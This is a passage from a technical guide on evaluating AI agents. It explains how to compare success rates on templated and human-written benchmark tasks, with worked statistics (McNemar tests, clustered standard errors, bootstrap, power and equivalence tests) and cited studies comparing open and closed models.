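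When comparing success rates on templated and human-written tasks, the standard for success matters as much as the grader's accuracy. If tests decide success on human-written coding tasks, missing documentation goes unnoticed and the gap between the two rates may look too small. The gap may look too large if reviewers require work that is ready to merge while the templated tasks need only the right database entry. Testers should decide what counts as finished before they see any results, and apply an equally demanding standard to both sets.

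### Checking both sets

The same people should review both sets of tasks before seeing how any agent did. Testers can mix the tasks and remove the labels that show where each came from. For each task, two reviewers write down what a finished job would look like under each reasonable reading of the request. They then check whether the grader would accept each of those results and whether it would pass an empty reply. Reviewers may still recognise a template from its wording, but they won't know which tasks would help or hurt a particular agent. Testers should use the same rule for repairing or dropping tasks in both sets.

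Next, people who neither wrote nor reviewed the tasks should attempt a random sample from each set, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Someone should check whether the person, the request or the grader caused each failure. A task that several people fail in the same way deserves particular attention.

Reviewers should grade a random sample of the agents' attempts by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The sample should include passes and failures from both the templated and the human-written tasks. If reviewers checked only surprising failures on human-written tasks, they would correct overly strict grading there but miss false passes on templated tasks. The gap in success rates would then shrink because only one kind of error had been corrected.

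Reviewers can use these samples to correct the success rates. Suppose an agent scores 70% on templated tasks and 55% on human-written ones, and reviewers regrade 50 passes and 50 failures from each set.

| | Templated tasks | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 70% | 55% |
| Passes that reviewers confirm | 47 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Failures that reviewers judge correct | 2 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
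| Corrected success | 67% | 63% |

The corrected rate for the human-written tasks is 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.20, or about 63%, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 4. But the 0.20 comes from 10 cases in 50 and has a margin of about 11 points. That alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 5 points, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. Grading more of the failures on human-written tasks would narrow that margin most.

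If the review leads to a new grader, testers need to regrade every agent's attempts, including those from earlier tests. They can do this without rerunning the agents if they have saved enough of each attempt. WebArena-Verified, for instance, grades from a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website.

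## Building and analysing a paired subset

Even with sound graders and clear requests, two separately written task sets can contain different jobs. A paired subset avoids this by matching each templated task to a human-written one with the same goal, starting state and grader. The two tasks then differ mainly in the phrasing of the request, as in the ALFWorld wording tests.

### Writing the pairs

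Testers first draw templates at random from the benchmark's list, because drawing tasks would favour templates with many instances. If the agent trained on some of the templates, testers should sample the trained and held-out templates separately, and include far more held-out tasks than the 15 that Gan and colleagues had.

They then fill the slots with new values and, where the benchmark allows it, change the data behind them. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) show why changing the data matters. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts, then had a small script repeat them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, where a task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded on 71.1% of the tasks and the model on 70.6%. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance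 and starting screen of 15 phone apps, the script succeeded on 6.9% and the model on 45.7%. An agent that recognised a published starting state and repeated a memorised sequence could pass both versions of a pair, and comparing its results on the two would not reveal the memorisation.

The next step is to explain the task to a writer without showing the template's wording. For the template "Cancel all future meetings with {name}", the writer could see a calendar with Carlos's meetings, the same calendar without them, and a note that he has left the company. The writer then writes the request as they would send it to an assistant. The note is necessary because the two calendars can fit several requests. Without it, a writer who saw three meetings disappear might ask the assistant to cancel those three by date.

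A second person reads the finished request alongside the starting state and describes what the calendar should look like afterwards. If the description differs from the result the grader accepts, the two requests in the pair have different goals, and the testers revise or discard the pair before any agent attempts it. They should also report how many pairs they discarded. A request that leaves out a necessary detail may be realistic, but it belongs in a separate set because the agent would have to guess something that the template states.

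Software can catch some faults in the shared starting state. D'Oro and colleagues check that each task is possible, for instance that an account holds enough money for the requested transfer. They also run the grader before the agent does anything and exclude any task that already passes.

Testers can also start from requests that people have written for their own purposes, keep those that an existing template could express, and fill in the template to match. These pairs better reflect what people ask for, but many requests won't fit any template. The share that fits shows how much of the real work the paired subset can cover.

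### Running both versions

The agent attempts both versions with the same scaffold, tools and step limit. Testers shuffle the order of attempts and reset the environment after each one. They also clear any memory the agent keeps, so it cannot solve the second version with steps it learned from the first. Each version gets the same number of runs, ideally several, because a single run tells testers little about a task the agent solves half the time.

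Testers write down how they will analyse the results before the first run, since it is easy to prefer whichever method gives the more interesting answer. They decide whether pairs or templates get equal weight, which statistical test to use, and what to do when the software crashes. When Tran and colleagues compared phone agents with and without a list of steps, they dropped the whole pair if the infrastructure failed under either condition.

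The main measure should be the share of runs that succeed. Some researchers instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. D'Oro and colleagues argue that this makes sense for code, where a developer can test several candidate programs and keep the best, but not for an agent whose failed attempts change the data in an app. Pass@k can also hide a gap between templated and human-written tasks. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on a templated task and 60% on its human-written partner, its chance of at least one success in three runs is 99.9% on the first and 93.6% on the second, which reduces the gap from 30 points to about six.

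Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against making runs more alike by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. A lower temperature changes how the model behaves. It can also turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, and averaging over runs reduces only the former.

### The gap in 60 pairs

Suppose testers draw 60 templates, write one pair for each, and run an agent once on each version. The results below are invented.

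| | Passes human-written version | Fails human-written version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes templated version | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| Fails templated version | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The agent's success rate is 75% on the templated tasks and 60% on the human-written ones, a gap of 15 points. The pairs with the same result in both versions do not contribute to it. If the agent solves *b* pairs only as templated and *c* only as human-written, out of *n* pairs, the gap is:

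gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (12 − 3) / 60 = 15 points

The exact McNemar test shows how easily chance could produce such a result. It uses only the *b* + *c* pairs with different results, here 15. If the version made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the results did. When *b* and *c* differ and *m* is the smaller of them:

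p = 2 × [C(*b*+*c*, 0) + C(*b*+*c*, 1) + … + C(*b*+*c*, *m*)] / 2^(*b*+*c*)

For example, C(15, 3) is the number of ways to choose 3 pairs out of 15, which is 455. The sum here is 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576, so p is 2 × 576 / 32,768, or about 0.035. The gap is therefore statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its rate of false alarms, meaning significant results when there is no real difference, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2% at a threshold that allows up to 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the p-value. In the example, that probability is 455 / 32,768, or 0.014, so p falls to 0.021. The mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in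 their scenarios. Either version is defensible if the testers choose it before seeing the results.

A p-value does not show how large the gap might be. For that, testers need the standard error, which measures how far an observed gap typically falls from the true one. The statistical guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* gives this formula:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

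The standard error here is √(15 − 81/60) / 60, or 6.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, so it runs from about 3 to 27 points. The agent probably does worse on the human-written versions, but the difference could be trivial or very large.

If the testers treated the results as coming from two independent sets of 60 tasks, the standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 60), or 8.4 points. The interval would run from −1.5 to 31.5 points, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because the agent tends to pass or fail both versions of a task together. In this example the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.47, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Miller calls this gain in precision "free", since it requires no extra tasks or runs.

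The paired interval is probably still a little too narrow. Its formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates. For a single model tested on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that every success rate is equally plausible and then update it with the data.

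The formula fails when an agent gets the same result on both tasks in every pair. The standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the gap is zero. With 20 such pairs, results could still differ in up to about 14% of all possible pairs, so the gap could be that large.

### When pairs share a template

The calculation so far treats the pairs as independent, which is reasonable only with one pair per template. An agent that depends on the words "Cancel all future meetings with" may pass the templated version and fail the human-written one for both Carlos and Nadia, so the second pair adds little new evidence.

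Suppose that the 60 pairs came from 30 templates, with two pairs each, and that the differences for two pairs from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. With *m* pairs per template and a correlation of *r*, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* = 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3

The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √1.3, from 6.2 to 7.0 points, and the interval widens to about 1 to 29 points. With ten pairs per template, the variance would grow by a factor of 3.7, and 60 pairs would give about as much information as 16 independent ones.

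The exact McNemar test has the same weakness. It treats the 15 pairs with different results as independent, so its p-value of 0.035 would be too low if some of those pairs shared a template. Sixty pairs from 30 templates would be weak evidence of any gap, because the lower end of the interval is already so close to zero.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller measured how much standard errors grow when benchmark questions come in groups. On MGSM, which repeats each school maths question in several languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 with ten questions per group. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05. These figures are for models' scores, however, and the correlation between paired differences may be lower, because a hard template lowers the scores on both versions.

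Testers can use Miller's method to calculate the standard error without guessing the correlation. They subtract the overall gap from each pair's difference, add up the results within each template and square each template's total. They then add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of pairs.

In the five app categories where Tran and colleagues found that a list of steps helped, the list turned 265 failures into successes and 193 successes into failures, out of 2,285 pairs. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.001, and the simple formula gives an interval of 1.3 to 5.0 points around the 3.2-point gain. But the pairs came from only 115 agent-app combinations. When Tran and colleagues allowed for that, the interval was 0.3 to 6.1 points, which barely excludes zero. With about 20 pairs per combination, a correlation of only 0.08 between pairs within a combination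 would widen the interval that much.

### Resampling whole templates

Tran and colleagues calculated their interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The bootstrap is practical for a paired subset because it works with unequal numbers of pairs per template and several runs per task.

With 30 templates, the computer draws 30 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all the pairs from each drawn template, keeping both versions of each pair together, and calculates the gap. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

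D'Oro and colleagues used simulations based on DigiWorld results to test how resampling at the wrong level affects confidence intervals. When they resampled only the repeated runs, their nominal 95% intervals contained the agent's true success rate 17% of the time. Resampling the environment's settings as well, such as its data and colours, raised this to 56%. It reached 95% only when they also resampled the templates. The first two methods hold the templates fixed, but a tester usually wants to know how the agent performs on similar tasks in general.

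Resampling templates without resampling the runs is usually enough, since each template's results already include the variation between its runs. Resampling every level can make intervals too wide. In another of D'Oro and colleagues' simulations, where tasks within an app were equally difficult, the intervals from this method contained the true value every time instead of the intended 95% of the time.

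The bootstrap does not fix the problem of small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow with few questions, and resampling cannot add templates the testers never sampled. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups was reliable at every sample size.

### What repeated runs can add

With several runs per version, each pair has two success rates instead of two pass-or-fail results. The difference within a pair might be 80% minus 40%, and the gap is the average of these differences across pairs. Five runs on each of 60 pairs still give a sample size of 60. Counting the runs as 300 separate observations would be the same mistake as ignoring shared templates, because runs of the same task are not independent.

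McNemar's test no longer applies directly, but testers can use the same idea: if the version made no difference, the labels "templated" and "human-written" would be interchangeable. They can pick templates at random, swap the labels on all the tasks from each one, and recalculate the gap. After repeating this thousands of times, they can count how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one.

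Miller's formula shows how much repeated runs reduce the uncertainty. For *n* pairs from separate templates, with *k* runs of each version:

variance of the gap = (*V* + *R*₁/*k* + *R*₂/*k*) / *n*

*V* measures how much the true difference varies from pair to pair, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ measure the variation between runs of the templated and human-written versions. In the 60-pair example, the three add up to 0.2275. Suppose *R*₁ and *R*₂ are each 0.07, leaving 0.0875 for *V*. Running each version five times would lower the total to 0.1155 and the standard error from 6.2 to 4.4 points. If the gap stayed at 15 points, the interval would narrow from 3–27 to about 6–24. Unlimited runs would lower the standard error only to 3.8 points, because the testers would still have only 60 pairs.

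The value of more runs depends on how much of the variation comes from the runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was typically about 8 points with paired single runs, but 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs. The pattern may differ for one agent on two versions of a task, so testers should measure the variation in a small pilot. In D'Oro and colleagues' results, about 68% of task configurations had a success rate of 0% and the other 32% had a rate of 100%. If an agent is that consistent, adding templates will help more than adding runs.

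Repeated runs also guard against reading too much into individual pairs. Even after three successes in three runs, the Wilson interval, which D'Oro and colleagues recommend for small numbers of runs, puts the true success rate between 44% and 100%. When they changed only the app's visual theme, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the same task rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points, partly by chance. If an agent passes the templated version of a task and fails the human-written one, the pair is therefore worth examining, but it is not evidence that the wording caused the failure.

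### How many pairs to write

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap that testers want to detect and on how often the two versions give different results. The calculator page *mcnemar 2 sided* uses a formula from a 1987 article by Connor. If *g* is the true gap and *d* is the share of pairs with different results, both written as fractions, the number of pairs is:

*n* = [(1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²)) / *g*]²

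This gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, with one run per version. The table shows approximate results for one pair per template, and for two pairs per template with a correlation of 0.3.

| Pairs with different results | True gap | One pair per template | Two pairs per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 points | 120 | 150 |
| 25% | 10 points | 190 | 250 |
| 40% | 10 points | 310 | 410 |
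| 15% | 5 points | 470 | 610 |
| 25% | 5 points | 780 | 1,020 |
| 40% | 5 points | 1,250 | 1,630 |

In the 60-pair example, the two tasks had different results in 25% of pairs. At that rate, detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 190 pairs and a gap of 5 points about 780, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The exact McNemar test needs somewhat more. Averaging over several runs reduces the number, and with the run-to-run variation assumed above, five runs would roughly halve it.

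Sixty pairs are too few to reliably detect even a true gap of 15 points, since the result would be significant only about 65% of the time. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the gaps they find. If the two outcomes differ in 15 of the 60 pairs, a split of 11 to 4 gives a p-value of 0.12, so a significant result requires a split of at least 12 to 3, which is an observed gap of at least 15 points. If the true gap were 10 points, every significant result from such a study in the expected direction would overstate it.

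Testers can always write more pairs, but the number of templates in a benchmark limits how much information those pairs add. With a correlation of 0.3, pairs from WorkBench's 69 templates provide at most as much information as 69 / 0.3, or 230, independent pairs. Reaching the equivalent of 190 would take 12 pairs per template, or 828 in total. WebArena has 241 templates, so testers could get 190 independent pairs by using one from each of 190 templates. Detecting a gap of 5 points with single runs is impractical on either benchmark unless the correlation or the share of differing pairs is much lower than assumed here.

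### Showing that a gap is small

A small study can easily miss a large gap, so finding no significant gap does not show that success on the templates carries over. Suppose that another agent solves only the templated version in 8 of the 60 pairs and only the human-written version in 6. The gap is 3 points, with a p-value of 0.79 and a 95% interval from −9 to 16 points. The data are compatible with a gap as large as the first agent's, and also with the agent doing better on human-written requests.

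For an equivalence test, testers first choose a margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter for the decision at hand. If a company would still choose the same agent after a loss of up to 5 points, the margin is 5 points. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, but an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other. The data rule this out at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, lies between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because there are two one-sided tests, one for each end, at 5% each.

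The second agent's 90% interval runs from about −7 to 14 points, which is too wide to establish whether there is a gap. Suppose the testers instead had 600 pairs, each from a different template, and the agent solved only the templated version in 75 pairs and only the human-written version in 65. The gap would be 1.7 points, with a 90% interval from −1.6 to 4.9, just inside the margin. If those pairs had come from 300 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same template, the upper end would be 5.4 points and the agent would fail the test.

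Testers have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose one just above the upper limit they found, such as 6 points after finding 5.4, and nearly any study could appear to show equivalence. A narrower margin requires more pairs. If the true gap is zero and 25% of pairs have different results, an 80% chance of passing requires about 210 pairs for a margin of 10 points and 860 for a margin of 5. Any real gap, even one well inside the margin, raises those numbers.

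If testers care only about whether the templates overstate the agent's success rate, they need to check only the upper end of the interval, and a 5-point margin then requires only about 620 pairs. They should still report *b* and *c* as well as the gap. Suppose an agent solves 75 of 600 pairs only in the templated version and 65 only in the human-written version. Its two success rates are nearly equal, but its result differs between versions in 140 pairs. Running the same version twice shows how many such differences to expect by chance. If the two versions disagree much more often than repeated runs do, the wording affects which requests succeed, even though it barely changes the overall success rate.

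## Comparing open and closed models

An agent that does worse on human-written tasks may have overfitted to the templates, or the new tasks may just be harder. One way to investigate is to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the owner's service. If developers tuned one group more closely to public templates, that group's success rate should fall further on new tasks. It could be either group, because anyone can train an open model on a benchmark's templates, and the owner of a closed model can do the same without telling anyone.

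### The difference between two gaps

The quantity of interest is the difference between gaps, which is one group's gap minus the other's:

difference between gaps = (open templated − open human-written) − (closed templated − closed human-written)

Extra difficulty doesn't change the gap between open and closed models if it lowers both groups' success rates by the same number of percentage points. Often the drops differ, because a model that rarely fails has less room to show a difference. The results below are invented.

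| Model | Templated | Human-written | Gap | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 0.54 |
| Open | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.69 |

The open model's success rate drops 9 points more than the closed model's, but the two losses are much closer when measured in log-odds (last column). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1. The 9-point difference is therefore weaker evidence that the open model has overfitted than it seems.

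Log-odds are a natural scale for the comparison because they separate a model's capability from a task's difficulty. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses this formula to combine results from many benchmarks:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The log-odds of success equal θ − δ, where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If δ is 0.54 higher for the human-written tasks, the closed model falls from 90% to 84% and the open model falls from 75% to about 64%. The open model would lose 11 points even without overfitting. Its lower starting success rate explains about 5 of the 9 points, leaving fewer than 4 for overfitting or other causes.

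Log-odds are also unreliable near the ends of the scale, where one or two extra failures can change them a lot. It is safer to compare models that do equally well on the first set of tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) allows such a comparison, using 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Its 11 closed and 6 open models did almost equally well when they should act, but the closed models were 9.4 points more accurate when they should hold back. Different starting levels can't easily explain that gap. However, the result is about knowing when to hold back, not about templates.

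The difference between two agents' gaps is also less precise than either gap. In the earlier example with 60 pairs of tasks, one agent's gap had a standard error of 6.2 points. If a second agent's gap were equally uncertain and the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 8.8 points. Its 95% interval would extend 17 points each way, so a true difference of 9 points would usually go undetected.

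### A second school maths test

The best-known comparison of this kind used GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic word problems that developers often use to test language models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a new counterpart, GSM1k, and kept it private. The writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks, including one that kept the answers similar in size to GSM8k's.

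Much of the study's value comes from its evidence that GSM8k and GSM1k are equally hard. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both sets, though they solved very few problems in either.

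The table shows some of the results. The last column comes from a second prompt, which had a different answer format and worked examples from outside GSM8k.

| Model | Access | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | Open | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Open | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Open | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
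| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | Open | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Medium | Closed | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | Closed | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | Closed | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Most of the largest gaps are in open models, but the gaps vary with model family and size as much as with access. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did consistently worse on the new problems. The larger Llama 3 model lost little and the smaller one lost a lot, though both are open. The gaps also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8k with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, probably because the grader rejected answers in an unexpected format. Its gap changed from −3.1 to 6.4 points.

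Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strongest models' tiny gaps. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have taken this care with only its largest model.

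The ceiling problem doesn't fully explain the small gaps. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, a drop of 0.44 in log-odds. An equal drop in log-odds would have lowered GPT-4o's score by about 3.4 points, but it fell by 0.2.

The GSM1k study tested models that answer a question in one reply, not agents that take actions. It measured overfitting to familiar problems, since GSM8k is a fixed public list rather than a set of templates. Studies of agents could use the same design, in which people write a new set to the same specification, other people confirm that it is no harder, and many models attempt both sets.

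### Public and private tests of coding agents

No agent study has copied all of that design, but CAISI's evaluations do include private tests. In May 2026, CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was closer to a closed model released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. A developer could produce the same gap by choosing flattering benchmarks, without overfitting to any of them.

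CAISI's coding benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench, which is private and requires an agent to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The figures for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Access | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% |
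| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75% | 42% |

How open and closed models compare depends heavily on which closed model is used. The open models' scores drop about 30 points more than GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model that starts at nearly the same level as the open ones, drops just as much as they do. The drop seems to depend more on how capable the model is than on whether its weights are public. The table can't rule out overfitting to SWE-bench Verified in any of the last three models, because the two benchmarks involve different work and nobody matched their difficulty.

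### Withholding the method in NIBench

Open and closed agents differ much more on *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that was too new for developers to have tuned their models to it. *NIBench* tested 11 closed and 8 open models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks. Each task has two versions. One includes a protocol that names the software, processing steps and settings. The other omits the protocol and tells the agent to use standard settings wherever the goal doesn't specify them. The goal, scans, required files and grader are the same in both versions.

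Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Withholding the protocol lowered every model's score, by an average of 0.09 for closed models and 0.38 for open models.

Removing the protocol makes the instructions less detailed and changes the skill that the task requires. The agent has to know which programs to use, in what order and with what settings, rather than carry out a known procedure. The drop therefore doesn't count as overfitting, since a less capable model that had never seen a benchmark would also struggle to design an analysis that it could carry out with a protocol.

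The pattern across tasks supports that reading. Scores for the three best open models fell by 0.14 on single-operation tasks and by 0.61 on multi-step tasks. Small differences in knowledge add up over a sequence. An agent that makes each choice correctly 98% of the time gets five in a row right about 90% of the time, but an agent that is right 90% of the time per choice gets five in a row only 59% of the time.

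The ceiling problem is severe here too. With the protocol, the closed models scored between 0.935 and 0.994 and the open ones between 0.497 and 0.845, so every open model started below every closed one. Measured from the middle of each range, the closed models' fall of 0.09 is about 1.4 in log-odds and the open models' fall of 0.38 is about 1.6, so the fourfold difference between the raw falls almost disappears. These figures are approximate because log-odds change quickly near a perfect score, but they are reason enough not to treat 0.29, the difference between the two falls, as a measure of how much more the open models depend on instructions.

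### How the scaffold affects the comparison

Open and closed models often run in different scaffolds. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a test of agents that edit other models' weights, the closed models ran in command-line tools that set their own reply limits and automatically shortened long conversations. The open models ran with mixed reasoning settings. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) ran 19 open and 7 closed models in one scaffold, on tasks that involve writing rules to detect cyberattacks. Given enough turns to finish, the two best open models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones. A tighter turn limit could have made the open models look worse for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

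Using the same scaffold for every model removes this difference, but some models still cope better with a given scaffold than others. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) measures this on 729 tasks in three business systems, many of them adapted from WebArena and WorkArena. It compares three designs: a tool-use agent, which chooses from a fixed list of functions; a web agent, which operates a browser; and a terminal agent, which writes commands and code that communicate directly with the system.

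| Model | Access | Tool-use agent | Web agent | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Open | 31.9% | 34.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 23.4% | 25.0% | 46.1% |

Terminal agents did best overall with both open and closed models, followed by web agents and then tool-use agents. For three of the four closed models, terminal and web agents were within about a point of each other, and Opus did slightly better with the browser. With the open models, terminal agents were clearly ahead, but tool-use agents beat web agents in three of the six combinations of model and business system. For a company choosing a design, the terminal agent was therefore the best choice or close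 to it with either kind of model.

Although the order was the same across designs, the gap between the open model, Qwen, and the closed model, Gemini, was not. Qwen trailed Gemini by 5.2 points as a tool-use agent, 23.0 as a terminal agent and 34.1 as a web agent. If a tester ran a templated benchmark through the terminal and a human-written one through a browser, Bechard and colleagues' figures imply that the change of interface alone would lower Gemini's success rate by 8.6 points and Qwen's by 19.7. The gap between the models would then be 11 points wider on the human-written benchmark, even if both benchmarks contained exactly the same tasks.

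The study can't show whether these success rates carry over to human-written tasks. The ServiceNow part, for instance, has 33 task types, each with ten variants that differ only in their records and values.

### Size, age and training data

Model size is hard to separate from openness because researchers often choose open models small enough to run on their own machines. NIBench's open models all ran locally, and the two in the terminal study have about 30 billion parameters each. The GSM1k results for Llama 3 show how much size can matter within one open family. Testers usually can't match open and closed models by size, because owners of closed models seldom publish their sizes, but they can match them by success on the templated tasks. If one of two equally successful models has overfitted, its success rate should fall further on the new tasks.

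A newer model may have a larger or smaller gap between its success rates on templated and human-written tasks. Public templates have had more time to influence its training data or its developers' choices, which can widen the gap. But newer models are also usually more capable, which tends to narrow it. Comparing this year's closed models with last year's open ones mixes these two effects.

Even models released at the same time can differ in ways that testers don't notice. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with each weight stored less precisely, on its own servers, but used the closed models through their owners' services. To check that its setup hadn't weakened GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. The same check is worthwhile for any open model that a tester hosts.

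Undisclosed training data is the hardest confound for testers to address. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what it trained on. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) notes that the training cutoff dates of its open models are not public, so the models may have seen some of the test material. It also suggests that DR Tulu, a small open agent, did badly because it had overfitted to how its training benchmarks use tools.

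*BioStudyBench* (2026) rules out memorised answers by using 25 tasks from biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. With access to data and tools, the four closed models it tested averaged 89% and the four open ones 70%, so open models can trail on new tasks simply because they are less capable. However, the open GLM 5.3 (81.3%) beat the closed GPT-6 Luna (74.7%).

Knowing a model's training data would not fully explain its gap between benchmarks. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8k and GSM1k scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also overfit by collecting training problems that resemble a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores highest on it. Either could happen with an open or a closed model. Closed models also don't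 always lose less when conditions change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop of any agent that Tran and colleagues tested on unfamiliar apps.

### The same model before and after training

Most of these confounds disappear when testers compare an open model with itself. They run it on templated and human-written tasks, train it on the templates, and run it again in the same scaffold. The size, age and earlier training data are the same both times. The growth in the gap is then:

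growth in gap = gain on templated tasks − gain on human-written tasks

If training raises success by 30 points on the templated tasks and by 20 on the human-written ones, the gap grows by 10 points, but two thirds of the improvement carries over. Comparing an open model with a closed one could not show how much carries over. The MAG and ALFWorld-Para studies both used before-and-after comparisons, MAG with held-out templates and ALFWorld-Para with reworded goals.

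GSM1k's results include a similar pair, though the researchers did not design it as an experiment. The original Mistral 7B scored 39.1% on GSM8k and 36.4% on the new problems. Math-Shepherd, which other researchers made by training it further on mathematics, scored 82.6% and 75.4%. The gap between the two scores grew by 4.5 points, or by 6.3 with the second prompt, each with a margin of about 5 points. Although Math-Shepherd has one of the largest gaps in the study, most of its improvement was real, since its score on the new problems rose by 39 points, about 90% of the 43.5-point rise on GSM8k.

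A before-and-after comparison can still mislead. Training changes the starting level, so the ceiling problem can return, and a model that fails nearly everything before training has almost no gap at that point. The original model may also have seen the templates already, and the comparison would then measure only the additional overfitting. A third version of the model, trained for just as long on tasks from other templates, helps to interpret the result. If its gap grows equally, the cause is probably something other than the particular templates being tested.

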